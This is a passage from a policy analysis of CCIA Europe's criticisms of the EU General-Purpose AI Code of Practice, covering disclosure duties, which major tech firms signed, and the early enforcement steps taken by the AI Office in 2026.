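CCIA Europe's objection to lighter treatment of small firms has the least support in the Act. The drafters were following the co-legislators' instructions. Recital 109 calls for "simplified ways of compliance for SMEs, including start-ups", and Article 56(5) requires reporting commitments to reflect differences in size and capacity.

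The claim that the co-legislators had rejected such treatment probably goes back to 2023, when CCIA Europe campaigned against "asymmetric" rules that would have put heavier duties on large companies. CCIA Europe got what it wanted in that the Act's additional duties depend on a model's capabilities and reach, not on the size of its developer. However, the co-legislators did write relief for small firms into the law.

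The objection is sound on safety grounds, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous if a start-up trained it. The final chapter is largely consistent with this. Smaller signatories may give less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation, but they still have to assess the same risks and find evaluators.

Few small firms are likely to need even this relief for now. In a statement accompanying the *Safety & Security Chapter*, its chairs and vice-chairs said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold. Without an update, the chapter's burden on smaller developers would be a much more serious concern.

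### Disclosure and trade secrets

The Act itself determines much of what providers must document. Two of its annexes list the information for authorities and for companies that build on a model. The transparency section of the third draft put these items into a single Model Documentation Form, which it presented as a way to make compliance easier. The form shows which items are meant for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model.

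The final Transparency chapter keeps the form but limits its use. Gasiola explains that national authorities must go through the AI Office, and that a request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. These rules make CCIA Europe's general warning about trade secrets hard to defend.

CCIA Europe had a better case that the Safety and Security chapter went beyond the Act. Signatories with the most capable models must send the AI Office a Model Report before each release, whereas Article 53 lets them wait for a request. The report includes the model's system prompt, the results of relevant evaluations and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It must also describe, at a high level, the techniques the company intends to use to develop the model over the next six months, information that would be very valuable to a competitor.

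However, Article 56(5) provides for signatories to report regularly on what they have done, which gives the report a legal basis. The confidentiality rules in Article 55 expressly cover trade secrets. External evaluators who need confidential information must agree to protect it and must have suitable security arrangements. Leaks are still possible, and giving outsiders a version of a model with few safeguards is itself risky. The final chapter requires security measures to address that risk. When CCIA Europe warned in December that the Code would "directly threaten" the security of models, it identified a real trade-off but overstated it.

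Critics outside the industry thought the public would get too little information. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) complained that the third draft required providers to disclose only their contact details. MEPs later alleged that the Commission had allowed public transparency provisions to be removed from the final text at the last minute, according to the IAPP.

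## How CCIA Europe's members decided whether to sign

In its spring 2025 article for the Disruptive Competition Project, CCIA Europe argued that going beyond the AI Act "would disadvantage Code signatories compared to non-signatories". It said a voluntary tool had to be a "meaningful alternative" to a company's own way of showing compliance, and that companies would be willing to sign only a text that kept strictly to the Act. De Champris repeated the point about the final text in July. By 1 August, Google and Amazon had signed and Meta had refused.

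### Whether signing is a disadvantage

A signatory with one of the most capable models normally has to bring in outside evaluators and send the AI Office a report before each release. A competitor that has not signed has to do only what the Act requires, and it may find a cheaper way to do that. CCIA Europe reasons that if the AI Office accepts the cheaper way, the signatory has spent extra money for nothing.

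The European Commission argues the opposite on its page about the Code, promising signatories a smaller administrative burden and "more legal certainty and trust" than companies that prove compliance by other methods. The promise of a smaller burden is believable, since a non-signatory has to design and justify its own measures. Signatories also have a joint taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. This probably gives them some influence over how the AI Office interprets the Code's vaguer passages.

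The promise of legal certainty is weaker. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in a client alert, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025), that the Code "does not provide legal certainty", because following it is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act. This is correct, but a signatory at least knows which measures the AI Office will check, while a non-signatory has to find out whether the AI Office will accept its alternative.

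William Fry, another law firm, saw a large advantage in signing. Its *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* warned of a possible "two-tier system", in which the Commission would shield signatories from scrutiny for a year while non-signatories faced immediate legal risk. This exaggerates the difference, since non-signatories were also safe from the Commission's fines during that year. Signatories could expect more help, however, because the AI Office planned to work closely with providers, "in particular those who adhere to" the Code, according to EUbusiness.

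The Code can also affect the size of a fine. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a GPAI provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and must take commitments made under a code of practice into account when it sets the amount. Signatories are not guaranteed a lower fine. A company that kept most of its commitments could reasonably hope for one, but a company that ignored them might be fined more than if it had never signed.

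The right to withdraw also limits what a company risks by signing, although leaving would attract attention.

CCIA Europe's argument is weak mainly because it compared the Code with the text of the Act alone. A company deciding whether to sign has to compare the Code with whatever the AI Office will accept instead. After Meta refused to sign, a Commission spokesperson called the Code a "solid benchmark" and said that companies using other means risked more regulatory scrutiny, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*. If the AI Office expects roughly the same measures from everyone, a company that doesn't sign avoids little work and has more to explain. CCIA Europe would then be wrong that signatories are worse off, but its complaint about scope would become more serious, because a voluntary text would in practice apply to companies that had rejected it.

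### Which members had a decision to make

Most CCIA members, such as eBay, Uber and NordVPN, did not have to decide whether to sign, because developing models is not their main business. The members best known for developing large models are Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta.

Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta all appear as members in documents from around the time of the final Code. *Opposition to California age verification law makes allies of Big Tech, non-profits* (Biometric Update, August 2025) names Amazon, Google and Meta. *Dkt. 1 Complaint* (2025), which opened CCIA's October lawsuit against a Texas law on app stores, names Google, Apple and Amazon. Other members may offer smaller models, but the dispute over signing concerned a handful of companies at most. These documents do not name several prominent signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, as members, so those companies' decisions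 are not evidence for or against CCIA Europe's prediction about its own members.

### Meta refuses

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the final text came out, Meta announced that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the Code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews reported.

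This closely matches CCIA Europe's earlier criticism. On 10 July de Champris had complained of measures that "go beyond the AI Act's agreed scope" and of "additional legal uncertainty". Kaplan also cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Bosch, Siemens and Airbus, called on the Commission to "stop the clock", according to TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says*. CCIA Europe had used the same slogan in June.

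The resemblance does not show who influenced whom. Meta may have shaped the association's position as a member, or borrowed the association's wording. Both may also have used a criticism that was already common, since Freshfields and Martin Ebers had said much the same about earlier drafts. Meta had also attacked the Commission's work on GPAI models before, accusing it of stifling innovation.

Kaplan did not identify any measure, whereas de Champris had named external evaluations and three copyright measures. Readers therefore cannot tell from Kaplan's post which part of the Code Meta found unacceptable, or whether any change would have persuaded it to sign.

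The timing suggests that missing guidance did not determine whether members signed. Meta refused on the day the Commission published its guidelines, six days before the Commission published its template for training-data summaries.

### Google objects and signs

Google announced on 30 July that it would sign, three days before the duties for GPAI providers began to apply. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, said the final version "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals" than the text the drafters had started with, according to CIO Dive. He remained worried that the Act and the Code would slow the development and use of AI in Europe.

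Walker was concerned about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. These "could chill European model development and deployment", he said, according to Gulf Today's *Google joins EU code for powerful AI models rebuffed by Meta* (2025). CCIA Europe had complained about copyright and trade secrets since 2024. Walker repeated the complaint about trade secrets after de Champris had left it out of his July statement.

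Google also promised to work with the AI Office on implementation and estimated that Europe could gain €1.4 trillion a year by 2034 from using AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Sign EU AI Code, Warns of Competitiveness Risks* (2025). The estimate explains why Google cares about delays, but it covers AI use in general, not the cost of the Code itself.

The European Commission accepts signatures for individual chapters, so Google could have signed only the Safety and Security chapter and shown compliance with its copyright duties in some other way. Google signed the whole Code, as MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) noted. Google's objections to the copyright chapter were evidently not strong enough to make it opt out of that chapter, even though CCIA Europe had said the chapter was getting worse.

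### Amazon signs and Apple stays off the list

Amazon was among the first 26 signatories, which the Commission announced on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Amazon does not appear to have explained its decision publicly. It may have agreed with the Code or shared Google's reservations.

Apple has not appeared on the Commission's list of signatories and, unlike Meta, which refused publicly, does not seem to have given a reason. It may be waiting, since providers can still sign and the rules become enforceable a year later for existing models than for new ones, as IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025) explained. It may also have chosen another way to comply, or may think the Code offers it little.

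### What the decisions say about the prediction

Contrary to CCIA Europe's prediction, two of the three large members whose decisions are public signed the Code, which the association had called disproportionate. Most providers outside the association also signed. In its answers to questions about enforcement, the European Commission states that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code and are implementing it.

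Meta's refusal is still an example of the deterrent effect that CCIA Europe described. Meta is a major developer, so its absence matters more than a small firm's would. But Google made similar objections less than two weeks later and signed anyway, so those objections cannot by themselves explain why Meta refused. The companies must have judged something else differently, perhaps the burden of extra scrutiny or the value of good relations with the AI Office. Neither Kaplan nor Walker discussed those trade-offs in the published remarks.

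Google's signature does not prove that the Code is reasonable, either, because a company may sign a text it considers excessive if it expects refusing to be worse. According to the IAPP, the MEP Brando Benifei said there was "no excuse not to uphold the Code" after the concessions that providers had won. Walker's remark that the text had improved partly supports Benifei's point about concessions.

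De Champris did not say whether members should sign the code. This turned out to be prudent, because CCIA Europe soon had to represent both members that signed and a prominent one that refused.

### Enforcement and the first requests for information

The Commission's powers over GPAI providers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and impose fines, wherever the provider has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a company for refusing a request for information. These powers apply to Meta even though it did not sign the Code.

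Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advised companies to work out each model's timetable separately, because older models have more time, and to prepare for scrutiny by the AI Office. Lawyers at the firm had written CCIA Europe's 2024 study.

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon and Google, down from 26 first signatories in August 2025. The Commission doesn't explain the difference on its page. Meta and Apple were still not on the list. A separate code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, had over 180 signatories by the time enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. That code covers different duties, so its popularity doesn't show that the GPAI Code was too strict.

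The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The requests followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55.

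There were more requests than signatories, so some must have gone to companies that had not signed. It is not public whether Meta received one. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the Commission did not name the recipients, and the news site Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral but had received no answers by the time it published. The Commission does not appear to have taken any public action against Meta for staying out of the Code.

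Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. This may be the lighter supervision the Commission had promised signatories, but a company can talk to the AI Office without signing, so her explanation does not show that signing spared anyone a request.

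The best indication of how the AI Office treats non-signatories is Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2 December 2026). Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, and he found the AI Office's supervision very cooperative before August. He infers from the requests that the Office now expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the Code also sets the standard for companies that refused to sign it, much as Ebers had expected. Meta would then have avoided a formal commitment but would still have to do most of the work. But this is one practitioner's reading of the first requests, and the AI Office has not yet shown in a public decision how far an alternative may depart from the Code.

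Under draft EU rules, any of six investigative steps would also restart the five-year period in which the Commission can fine a provider, up to a limit of ten years, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). Companies could see the Commission's file only through outside advisers.

The Code does not appear to have changed. The Commission still presents it as the text published on 10 July 2025, so CCIA Europe has not obtained the "meaningful improvements" that de Champris asked for that day. The association seems to have turned to other subjects. In October 2026, the recent items on CCIA's Europe page covered telecoms fees, cloud services, data centres and the Digital Markets Act, but not the Code. The only old complaint still visible there was copyright, which had been the subject of a session at CCIA Europe's AI roundtable in June 2026.
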